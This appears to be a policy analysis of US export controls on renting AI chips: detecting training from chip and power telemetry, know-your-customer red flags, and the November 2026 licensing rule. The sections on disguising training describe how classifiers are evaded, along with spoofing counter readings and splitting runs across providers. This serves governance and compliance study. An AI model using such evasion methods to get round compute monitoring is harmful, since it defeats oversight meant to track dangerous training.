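The type of chip can also help indicate what a customer plans to do. Much scientific simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic, at which Nvidia's GB300 is far slower than the older H100, so a customer that leases thousands of GB300s is probably not planning to run such simulations. The length of the reservation is less informative, because a company that runs a popular chatbot may book a cluster for as long as a company that trains models.

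### How the workloads differ

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips stop about once a second to exchange results, and they use less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which power falls by about 30 percent each time. The training part of the model comes from earlier research based on published measurements.

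| Workload | Typical traffic between chips | Typical power draw |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | Heavy and regular, across the whole cluster | High, with a dip about every second |
| Fine-tuning | Regular, usually among fewer chips | A slower cycle with deeper dips |
| Inference | Mostly within groups of chips that share a copy of the model | Fluctuates as requests arrive, without a steady rhythm |
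| Scientific simulation | Often between chips handling neighbouring parts of the simulated space | Can repeat steadily, like training |
| Rendering | Little, because chips can draw separate frames | Varies with the complexity of the scene |

The patterns of training, fine-tuning and inference overlap. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, a training step takes between about 0.7 and 2 seconds and a fine-tuning step between 1.4 and 3.3 seconds, so a job with a two-second cycle could be either. The number of chips and the length of the job distinguish them better. Inference can also look regular, because a company running a model over millions of stored documents, with no users waiting, may repeat the same operation for days.

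### Experiments in telling them apart

In 2026, researchers tested whether software could recognise training from signals measured at the chip, its power cable and the data center's electricity supply.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into Nvidia chips to record nine measures once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor was. Their 1,404 runs on nine chip models included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else.

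In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update of the model's weights. The processor draws less power during this step than during the calculations before it, because the step mostly moves data in and out of memory.

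Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data to look for the once-a-second rhythm in the electricity supply of a whole data center. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of the periods without a large run. It needed only two meter readings a second, so an ordinary power meter might be enough.

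These error rates would produce many false alarms in daily use. Suppose 1,000 customers say they are not training, but ten of them are. One check at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would flag almost all of the ten, along with about 30 innocent customers, so three out of four alarms would be false. Repeated checks would help only if an innocent customer's workload didn't keep producing the same misleading pattern. A false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods means about three a day, but when Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's readings, they got only three in 2,000 simulated days.

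Scale is a bigger uncertainty, because the real experiments used at most eight chips at a time, while INF Tech rents about 2,300. Detection may get easier as clusters grow, because the dips in power come from many chips pausing together. On a single chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a training rhythm that changed power draw by only about 0.4 percent. But they have not yet tested their method on a real data center, and they had no measured data to check their model of inference against.

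Providers would also have to keep a classifier up to date. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warned that changes in hardware, software and training methods could make such techniques unreliable. Rahman and Tajdari's results on hardware are encouraging. When they trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on ordinary workloads. They could not test it on future training methods.

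### Customers who disguise their training

A customer can try to avoid detection by changing how its workload uses the chips. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 types of disguise, testing the classifier on each type after training it on the others. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest group, for which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The headline figure of 98.2 percent therefore overstates how well the classifier would work against a customer with a new method. The classifier did much better when the customer trained on several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent of these workloads, probably because the customer also had to hide the traffic between the chips.

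Disguising a training run takes extra computing power. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect 87 percent of the runs. In a separate test with a very small model, that disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality. If a model like DeepSeek-V3 needed the same proportion of extra computing, the disguise would add about $8 million to the $9 million of chip time at Jarvislabs' prices. This would deter most start-ups, but a large company or a government could afford it.

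All this assumes that the provider is honest and controls the instruments. Software reads the chip counters, so an operator working with its customer could replace the readings with old ones from a permitted job. When investigators suspect the operator itself, as in Megaspeed's case, they would need a meter that the operator could not alter. The readings may also be unreliable when a customer rents whole physical servers, because the customer then often controls the operating system that reports them.

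A detector also cannot show that a customer is splitting one training run across several providers. Each site may still show an ordinary training rhythm, but each provider will see only its own part.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model first generates many answers, which is inference. A program or another model scores them, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. This cycle may repeat thousands of times. Generating the answers often takes most of the time, and the developer may use separate chips for it, so much of the cluster can look as if it is running an ordinary chatbot service.

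DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1, so the method matters for some of the models that most worry the US government. The 2024 proposal clearly counted it as training, because the model learns from data. But none of the three 2026 studies lists it among the workloads. The closest evidence is from Rahman and Tajdari, who disguised training runs by mixing in inference. Their existing classifier detected about half of these runs. After they trained it on other disguises, it detected between 87 and 100 percent.

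An honest developer using reinforcement learning may therefore look like someone trying to hide a training run. A classifier that was more sensitive to mixed workloads would be better at finding both, but it might also flag companies that run several kinds of job on one cluster.

The proposal also did not explain whether providers should include token generation when estimating the operations "used in the training run". Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the total. The share is much higher if the developer discards most of the answers.

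### Inferring the purpose

Even a perfect classifier would not show why someone was training a model. A company can use the same chips, software and number of operations to train a model that identifies ships for a port authority or for a navy. The two cases differ in the data, the contract and what the customer does with the finished model. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently verify such details without looking at the customer's code or data.

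The 2024 definition partly avoided this problem because it was based on what a model could do rather than why the customer wanted it. A bank training a fraud detector and a criminal group planning attacks would both be covered if their models met the technical conditions. This approach is easier to apply but covers many harmless customers. Rules that restrict military use or exempt particular commercial uses, as the November 2026 rule does for recommender systems, require some evidence of purpose.

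The simplest evidence is a declaration from the customer, but the US-China Business Council points out that malicious actors can provide company and end-use information that looks valid. A declaration is still useful because a false one gives the provider grounds to close the account, and may give prosecutors a case. A contract can go further by prohibiting military work, requiring the customer to report a change of purpose and allowing an audit. However, the customer can still take the trained weights elsewhere, where the provider cannot see how they are used.

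The provider can also look at the customer's products, research papers, investors and known clients. INF Tech's provider, for example, could check whether the company sells the finance and science models it reportedly trains. These checks work better for an established company such as Tencent than for a new company with no website.

Chip data can help providers check what customers say they are doing. If a customer says it only runs a chatbot, but its whole cluster shows a steady training rhythm for two months, the provider has good reason to ask questions. But if the customer says it is training a medical model, the same rhythm would be equally consistent with training a military one.

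### Privacy promises and encryption

A provider could learn more by reading customers' files, but many customers would leave. They keep trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and some providers develop competing AI models. Contracts and data protection laws also restrict what providers may collect and share.

The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. CCIA and the US-China Business Council said the proposed reports might conflict with this rule. The conflict is mainly about disclosure, so the Act would not normally stop a provider from studying its own power meters.

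Encryption limits what a cloud provider can read. Customers commonly encrypt stored files and data travelling over the network, but chips have traditionally had to process unencrypted data in memory, which an administrator with enough access could in principle copy. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the data in a protected area of the hardware that even the provider's administrators cannot open. This protects honest customers from spying and theft, but it also stops the provider from checking what a dangerous customer is doing.

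A power meter would still work, because the chips draw electricity whether or not their memory is encrypted. But detailed measurements can reveal the design and weights of AI models, as earlier research cited by Gargiulo and Kulp did using physical signals from chips. A slow meter on the building's supply is therefore probably better for privacy than a fast probe on every chip, although it gives the provider less evidence about individual customers.

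### Letting customers prove what they ran

Confidential computing might also allow customers to prove some facts about a workload while keeping the rest secret. The process, called attestation, relies on a secret key stored in the hardware. When a program starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of its code and signs it with the key. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program they have already reviewed. If even one line of code has changed, the fingerprints will differ.

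A customer could use this to show that its chips ran only an approved inference program, which could not change the model's weights. It could also run an approved program that counts training operations or checks the data for biological sequences, and reports only the result. Heim and colleagues consider such proofs possible but say they need more technical development.

The provider would need proofs for every chip in the lease, or the customer could run the approved program on half of them and train on the rest. Someone would also have to review the approved programs and update them when the customer changed its software. And a proof can only establish what a program can test. Software may be able to detect biological sequences in a dataset, but it can't determine from pictures of ships whether the customer works for a navy.

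### Training on managed platforms

A customer can also train on a managed platform by uploading data and choosing a model and some settings, while the provider runs the job. A rule that covers only IaaS can miss this training because the customer may never control the underlying computers.

The 2024 proposal covers more services than the word "infrastructure" suggests. Its definition of IaaS includes managed services if the customer can run software that is not "predefined". It would probably cover a platform that accepts the customer's own training program, but might not cover one that only lets the customer upload examples to fine-tune an existing model, because the provider has chosen the software. The US-China Business Council thought the definition arguably covered platform and software services and objected to including them, saying they carry little risk.

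BIS made it harder to tell which services count as IaaS by including proxy services, even though Wilson Sonsini notes that customers use those for predefined tasks. Read that broadly, the definition could also cover fine-tuning services. In the proposal's examples, an American company that trains a model for a foreign client has to report it, even if it uses computers in another company's building. But the reporting duty applies to IaaS providers, so it is unclear whether a company that sells only a training service would have to report.

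Leaving such companies out would be strange, because they often know more about the training than a company that only rents out machines. A fine-tuning service knows which model the customer started with, how much data it used and how long the job took. It may also have access to the data, subject to its privacy promises. If it rents its computers from a larger American cloud company, the larger company may see only an American customer and not know that a foreign client ordered the training.

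## Acting on red flags

A provider seldom has proof of what a customer is training or for whom. Under American export law, a company can be liable if it had good enough reason to suspect the facts, even if it wasn't certain of them. A red flag, which is a circumstance that makes a transaction look suspicious, triggers the company's duty to find out more.

### What counts as knowledge

Many export restrictions apply only if a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, quotes the legal definition, under which knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. The definition gives no percentage. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability"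 and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known, but the definition still included the phrase in 2025. The 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers used nearly the same definition.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the know-your-customer guidance attached to the export regulations, explains how to act on this standard. If there are no red flags, a seller may generally rely on what the customer tells it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it knows. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the deal or send all the relevant information to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks having BIS treat the unexplained red flag as knowledge.

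A company can't protect itself by avoiding information that might raise suspicion. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the actual end use, and it usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so staff need a way to report suspicions to someone senior.

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security goes further by requiring chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers. They can no longer take a customer's word about its owners just because nothing looks odd.

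### The Cadence case

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and settle with BIS over exports to China, at a cost of $140 million. Carlson describes how Cadence's products reached China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. The nominal buyer was Central South CAD Center (CSCC). BIS based its settlement on Cadence having reason to know that CSCC was an alias for the university, so BIS did not have to show that Cadence actually knew.

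The evidence was spread across the company. CSCC's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Cadence's sales staff in China sent documents to CSCC employees at university email addresses, and its technicians installed hardware at university sites. Finance staff could find no internet presence or credit history for CSCC. The authorities did not allege that Cadence's only export compliance officer knew any of this. Under American law, prosecutors can combine what different employees know to establish that a company knew certain facts, but not that it had criminal intent.

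Cadence asked CSCC for a written assurance in January 2019 and obtained one from Phytium, the company that took over CSCC's contracts, but Carlson says neither step reduced the penalty. Several other customers kept downloading controlled software after BIS had listed them, because Cadence's systems failed to cut them off. A cloud provider could easily make the same mistake, since a customer's access continues until someone ends it.

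Cadence exported hardware, software and technology, so its case does not show how BIS would treat a company that only rented out computing power. The Megaspeed investigation involves a cloud company, but there were no known charges by late November 2026. Other operators may face questions about past rentals. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese and other covered companies remote access. The firm advises operators to reassess their enforcement risk.

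### When training for a customer may need a licence

On 13 May 2025, BIS published two documents that applied the knowledge standard to AI chips. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) updates the advisory opinions that had left cloud computing outside the export rules. It lists three activities that may need a licence:

- sending advanced chips to a company such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau
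- transferring chips that a provider already has to a new use or user within the same country, knowing that they will be used for such training
- providing support or services, as a US person, knowing that this will or may assist such training

All three also depend on the company knowing that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for Tencent would therefore not need a licence under this statement, unless the provider had reason to believe the model would also have one of those uses.

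It is open to argument how much reason is enough. BIS also says that access to advanced chips for training has the "potential" to enable such uses in these countries. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* concludes that the May 2025 documents are not regulations but still give exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. That seems too strong if it means that the general warning alone is enough, since a potential use is not necessarily highly probable. But the warning would make it harder for a provider to justify ignoring specific evidence, such as a customer's contract with an army laboratory.

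The third activity matters most for American cloud companies because it does not depend on a chip crossing a border. On its face, it could apply to a US provider renting out chips in Texas. It also has no minimum amount of computing power, unlike the November 2026 rule.

A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that BIS specifically mentioned non-American cloud providers, whereas its earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones. BIS warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these military or weapons uses, even if the companies had broken no rules. A Malaysian cloud company that depends on Nvidia chips has good reason to take the warning seriously.

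### The red flags

The second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 red flags. BIS wrote them for companies that sell chips, including those that sell to cloud providers. A cloud provider can apply many of them to its own customers, along with the older and more general list in *Supplement No. 3*. BIS describes both lists as incomplete.

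The guidance has no figures on how often honest customers raise these red flags. The last column below is a rough judgement for companies that buy or rent large numbers of AI chips.

| Subject | Examples from BIS's lists | How often an innocent customer would show them |
|---|---|---|
| Company history | No advanced chips before October 2022, or far more since then; little online presence; little business background | Almost always for the first two; often for the others if the company is new |
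| Ownership | The seller cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered; a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company | Sometimes, if investment funds own it; rarely for shared managers |
| Location | A home address for a large order; a virtual office or law office; an address similar to a listed party's | Often for small companies; sometimes for those in a shared office building |
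| Infrastructure | The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Rarely once the site is running; sometimes during construction |
| Payment | The customer offers cash for an expensive item normally sold on credit | Sometimes, if it has no credit history |
| Conduct during questioning | Evasive answers about the end use; refusal to sign a certification | Sometimes at first, to protect trade secrets; rarely after the provider offers confidentiality |

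The two flags about past chip purchases are the least useful. Together, they cover every buyer except those that already had advanced chips before October 2022 and have not significantly increased their purchases since. Few growing AI companies are in that group. A seller could use these flags to decide which customers to check first, but they are almost no help in judging whether a customer is honest.

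BIS was more careful with home addresses than with virtual offices. A home address counts as a red flag only if the customer orders more chips than it could need for personal use. The flag for virtual offices has no such limit, even though many start-ups use them.

The infrastructure flag is the best of the 11 for finding diverted chips. If a building doesn't have enough electricity for the servers a customer has ordered, either the project is behind schedule or the servers are going somewhere else. BIS recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor. It also suggests extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of these servers, roughly ten times the power needed for a cluster at the November 2026 threshold. However, this flag doesn't help assess an ordinary cloud customer, because the chips stay in the provider's building.

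None of the 11 flags concerns payment. The general list includes cash payments, but neither list mentions payment by a third party. This omission is surprising because Megaspeed's financing is a large part of the dispute about whom it was serving. The lists are incomplete, so a provider still has to ask about payments it cannot explain.

One red flag is a cloud company that buys chips but cannot or will not confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. An honest company would trigger this flag if it had Chinese customers, or if it let anyone sign up online and didn't know where all its customers were based. A dishonest company could avoid the flag by signing a false statement, so the flag is useful mainly because it gives the seller a reason to ask for customer records.

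Another BIS red flag applied when a provider helped a company from outside a group of favoured countries use rented computers to train a model whose weights were subject to export controls. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the model abroad and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. The November 2026 rule abolished the category of controlled weights, according to Morrison Foerster, so this red flag no longer applies to anything.

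### Checks before a sale

The May 2025 guidance recommends seven checks, which BIS particularly wants companies to apply to new customers and to cloud providers outside a group of allied countries. The seller should look at when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. It should tell customers that the chips are subject to US export rules and get a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. It should also check the data center's size and get written confirmation that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers.

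BIS also suggests that cloud companies buying chips promise not to let companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau train AI models on them. This promise is broader than the licence requirement in the policy statement because it makes no exception for civilian models. A seller that insisted on it would be asking cloud companies to give up business that BIS has not clearly prohibited. Refusing to make the promise may still be a red flag.

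Most of these checks produce statements written by the customer, which can catch careless lies, such as a telephone number from the wrong country. After Cadence, however, a seller with contrary evidence cannot rely on a signed statement to protect it. A site visit, a business licence or a shareholder register lets the seller check the customer's account against other evidence.

### Reporting a training run

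The 2024 proposal's duty to report foreign customers' large training runs also depends on knowledge. A provider would have to report once it knew, or had reason to know, of a transaction that could lead to such a run. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these deadlines:

- The provider would report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it.
- A foreign reseller would report to its American provider on the same schedule, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.
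- The provider would answer any further questions from Commerce within 15 days.
- It would correct a mistake within 15 days of discovering it.

A reseller's deadline for reporting to its provider can fall after the provider's own reporting deadline. If a reseller learns on day 40 that its customer is training a covered model, it has until day 55 to tell the provider. But the provider's deadline passed on day 30, before either company knew there was anything to report.

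In BIS's first example, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model, and the agreement itself is the transaction. Commerce could therefore learn about a training run before it begins. In another example, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits. The investment is reportable if the company has reason to believe the developer will spend the credits on a covered model. A smaller project can also become reportable if it changes, or if new results during training show that the model will meet the technical conditions.

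The report would include the identity and payment data that the provider collects when opening an account, and the locations the training request came from. It would also include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the type of chip. The provider would already have most of this, or could estimate it from the contract.

Other parts would be harder to fill in. Commerce wanted to know about training practices, policies for protecting the model's weights, and any security incidents in the past four years that had given someone unauthorised access to weights or source code. It did not specify whether it meant the customer's security or the provider's. If it meant the customer's, the provider would have to ask the customer, who might not want to tell a supplier about a theft.

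The form has no question about what the customer wants the model for, although Commerce could ask for more information about national security risks. The government would learn of a training run from the report, but the customer would not need permission to train, and the provider would not have to wait for a reply.

If a foreign reseller failed to report, the American provider would have to ask it for written proof that it had fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would suspend its service until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

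### Presuming that a customer is training

BIS asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model that met the technical conditions. A presumption would help Commerce when a provider claimed not to know what its customer was doing. It could also help providers by making clear when to report.

The May 2025 red flags would be a poor basis for such a presumption, because a provider can't infer anything about the workload from a virtual office or an unknown parent company. The size of a lease would be better evidence. A provider could presume training if the lease allowed more than a set amount of computing. But this rule would also cover companies running large chatbots, so those companies would need a way to show that they were not training. The steady rhythm that training produces in the chips' power use would be more specific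 evidence, though many providers don't yet have the tools to recognise it.

The proposal's red flags are signs of cyberattack, so BIS would have needed a separate definition for signs of AI training. BIS also asked whether providers should report red flags to the government. The government could then receive many reports about customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Special measures

The 2024 proposal would also let the Commerce Secretary bar American cloud providers from serving certain foreign customers, or set conditions for serving them. BIS calls these restrictions "special measures." One kind would apply to a particular foreign person or company, and the other to foreign customers in a whole jurisdiction.

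To restrict a particular customer, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to find that the customer had a pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others used for it. To restrict a jurisdiction, the Secretary would need to find that a "significant number" of foreign persons there were doing either of these things. BIS did not say how many would be significant.

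| Stage | Factors for a particular customer | Factors for a jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Making the finding | How far it uses or offers American cloud services for attacks; how much of the service it offers is for legitimate business; whether a milder response would be enough | Whether attackers have obtained services there, including through resellers; how many attacks come from there; whether its authorities help American investigators |
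| Choosing the measure | Harm to American providers' competitiveness, to legitimate business, and to security, investigations, supply chains, foreign policy or public health | The same |

Only the first column includes the question of whether a milder measure would work. That seems backwards, because restricting a jurisdiction would affect far more innocent customers. A hospital could lose its American cloud account because of hackers elsewhere in the country. The Secretary would have to consider such harm when choosing the measure, but could still go ahead.

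The Secretary would consult the heads of the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, publish an unclassified explanation, and notify Congress within ten days. A measure would last no more than 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

BIS was inconsistent about when a special measure would begin. The rule's introduction says 30 days after publication. The text of the rule says the measure applies as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, but that no provider has to act on it for 180 days. Either delay gives an attacker plenty of time to find another server. Special measures would work better against a reseller that had built a business around serving attackers, because its customers and contracts are harder to move.

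Companies that commented in 2021 worried that the threat of these measures would drive foreign customers to non-American clouds. The measures would also be limited for AI training because the required findings concern cyberattacks. Commerce could not restrict ByteDance's account simply because ByteDance was training a large model, even one that met the definition for reporting.

### A worked case

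Suppose an American provider with a data center in Malaysia receives an order from a Singapore company founded four months ago. The company wants to reserve 1,000 H100s for a year, at a cost of about $28 million. Another business will pay, and the company refuses to name its end users.

The company's age and the size of its order aren't enough reason to turn it away, since a well-funded start-up could look the same. But together with the unexplained payer and the refusal, they warrant an investigation before the provider turns on the chips. The order amounts to 15.8 million TPP, so if the company has a Chinese parent, this lease alone would exceed the November 2026 threshold. In a year at 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training run used.

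The provider should first collect what its own staff know. The salesperson may have met the founders, and the finance team will have looked for a credit history. A support engineer may have noticed that the customer's technicians write from another company's email addresses, as happened at Cadence.

The provider should then clarify what "end users" means. A company that plans to run a public chatbot could have millions of users whom it cannot name in advance, while one that plans to sublet the cluster probably has a few corporate tenants and knows who they are. The provider therefore needs to ask who will run jobs on the chips.

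| Question | An answer that would clear the doubt | An answer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company? | Shareholder records that lead to identifiable owners, with no parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau | A signed statement that it has no Chinese parent, and a holding company nobody can trace |
| Why does it need 1,000 chips? | A funding agreement, experienced engineers and a technical plan that fits the cluster | A one-page website and a contact who cannot describe the work |
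| Who is paying? | A known investor, from its own bank account and under a written agreement | A trading company with no clear connection to the business |
| Who will run jobs on the chips? | Its own staff, or named tenants whose headquarters and parents the provider can check | "Our clients are confidential" |

If all the answers are in the second column and the documents support them, the provider can accept the order. It should keep a record of what it checked and write the answers into the contract, along with a ban on adding tenants without notice.

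An honest answer can also raise a licence question. Suppose the company names one tenant, a game studio in Shanghai. The provider now knows who will use the chips, but it also has actual knowledge that the lease would put the data center over the threshold for a Chinese company. It has to resolve the licence question before going ahead, even though the chips originally arrived for another purpose, because Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule also covers later changes of use.

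The company might offer to take only 700 chips, which would bring the lease down to 11 million TPP, but the provider still would not know who was using them. The May 2025 policy statement on military intelligence and weapons has no minimum size, and a customer that shrinks its order as soon as it hears about a threshold gives the provider another reason for suspicion. Paying from its own account would not help much either if the money still came from the same unexplained business.

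If a customer bought the servers and installed them elsewhere, having a Chinese parent company would be a problem at any size. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement for chip exports applies to a company with a Chinese parent wherever that company is located.

If the company is worried about confidentiality, the provider could sign a non-disclosure agreement or let an independent auditor check the tenants' contracts. The auditor would have to report at least where each tenant and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Leaving this out would look like a way to keep the provider from learning it.

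If the company still refuses, the provider should turn down the order or take the case to BIS. An application would probably fail, because BIS requires documents about the transaction and the provider could not say who would use the chips. Turning down the order would cost the provider a $28 million contract, and the company might try another provider that asked fewer questions.

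## Requiring a licence: the November 2026 rule and the bill before the Senate

Before 19 November 2026, a cloud provider that found a Shanghai game studio behind a Singapore company's order could usually serve the studio without asking the US government for a licence, as long as the provider had no Chinese parent company. The November 2026 rule added 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, someone in the supply chain needs a licence before advanced chips go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. A bill before the Senate would also let BIS require a licence for renting out the computing power.

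### What the rule covers

The new section applies to chips in export category 3A090 and to the servers and other computers in category 4A090 that contain them. Since 2023, a chip has belonged to the top tier of 3A090 if it has at least 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's score. According to Morrison Foerster, the section also covers related software and technology, and products containing these chips that BIS classifies under another heading, such as encryption equipment. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that manufacturers also sell separately.

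Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so many never pass through the United States. American law covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad with American technology as if they were American. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that scope, American law might not have covered a shipment from Taiwan to Japan.

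The rule newly requires a licence for sales to data centers outside embargoed countries, for example in Japan or Canada, if they serve customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. This requirement applies when those customers' access exceeds 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, at one data center or a group of linked ones. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the rule as restricting sales to data centers in embargoed countries, but those sales already needed a licence.

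The Bureau of Industry and Security included both direct and indirect access. If a Singapore reseller rents chips from a Malaysian operator and passes them on to a company in Beijing, the computing power the Beijing company uses counts. The bureau says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, so a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot is covered. A provider therefore doesn't need to work out whether a customer is training a model unless the customer claims an exemption.

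As worded, the requirement applies to any covered chips going into such a data center, no matter which customers will use them. If an operator in Osaka has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, its next shipment of chips may need a licence even if a Japanese hospital will use all of them. The operator would have a strong reason to serve its Chinese customers from a separate data center, but that would help only if the two sites were not linked.

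The usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply. US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. Under the new section, a covered chip stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign system. Few ordinary AI servers would have qualified for the exemption anyway, because AI chips account for most of their cost. The change matters more for larger systems in which the chips are a small part of the price. Morrison Foerster says companies lose the exemption when there is knowledge of the prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain". Read literally, that means a company shipping servers could lose the exemption because of something only its supplier knew.

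### Who needs the licence

The supplier, not the Chinese customer, must apply for the licence. It needs one to export the chips, ship them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country if it knows at the time that they will go into a covered data center. As usual in export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that they will.

Suppose a server maker ships 2,000 H100s to the Osaka operator in January, after checking that all the operator's customers are Japanese. The server maker doesn't need a licence under the new section. In June, the operator agrees to rent 800 of the chips, or 12.7 million TPP, to a Chinese game studio. The operator now needs a licence because the use has changed, even though no hardware moves. The server maker has done nothing wrong unless it had reason in January to expect the lease.

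The duty applies to the data center's owner, its operator or any other party making the transfer, even if that party had no role in the original sale. A company that buys a bankrupt data center must therefore follow the rule even if someone else imported the chips. An operator can also cross the threshold gradually. If it already rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers and adds 100 more, it needs a licence.

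BIS has limited means of finding out about such changes in foreign buildings, and it can't send inspectors into a Japanese data center without Japan's agreement. But it can cut off an operator's supply of chips by putting it on the Entity List. It also warns governments that tolerate evasion that they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. These threats work best on operators that want to keep buying Nvidia's newest products, and less well on those that already have all the chips they need.

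### The extra requirement in five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who rents them. This lets BIS examine a Malaysian operator before its first chips arrive and attach conditions on which customers it may serve.

American-headquartered companies, which Stan says must file monthly reports, are exempt from the country licence requirement but not from the end-use requirement. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips without a country licence, but it still needs an end-use licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance. The British company Nscale would need BIS's permission for any new chips in Indonesia, even if it stopped serving Tencent. Tencent's Japanese provider is subject only to the end-use requirement, because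 Japan is not one of the five countries.

### How BIS will review applications

BIS will consider end-use applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or refusal. It is stricter when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to own the chips, and its January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of refusal for exports to those subsidiaries. The table shows how a Chinese company might obtain the use of 1,000 H200s, which together have 15.8 million TPP.

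| Route | Licence requirement | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the chips and install them in China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter provides the required certifications |
| Have a subsidiary in Japan buy them | Yes | Presumption of refusal |
| Rent them from an independent operator in Japan | Yes, for the party exporting or transferring the chips | Case by case |
| Rent them from a data center in Texas | None under the new section | None |

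Strangely, BIS treats a subsidiary in Japan more harshly than its parent in Shanghai, because it relaxed its policy for H200s sent to China but not its policy for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Renting through an independent operator also remains easier than buying through a subsidiary, although BIS presents the new rule as a "logical extension" of the controls on buying.

One practical argument for the difference is that an operator can cut off a tenant but can't take back chips that the tenant owns. A licence could require the operator to cut off a customer that begins military work. BIS could also borrow conditions from its H200 policy, such as a list of remote users. But case-by-case review lets BIS approve nearly everything or nearly nothing, and operators won't know which until it has decided some applications.

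### Renting is still not an export

The new Section 744.24 regulates the chip rather than the rental of its computing power. It treats supplying large amounts of computing power to certain companies as a restricted use of a chip. BIS has used end-use controls like this for decades. For example, an ordinary pump may need a licence if the seller knows it will go to a nuclear weapons program.

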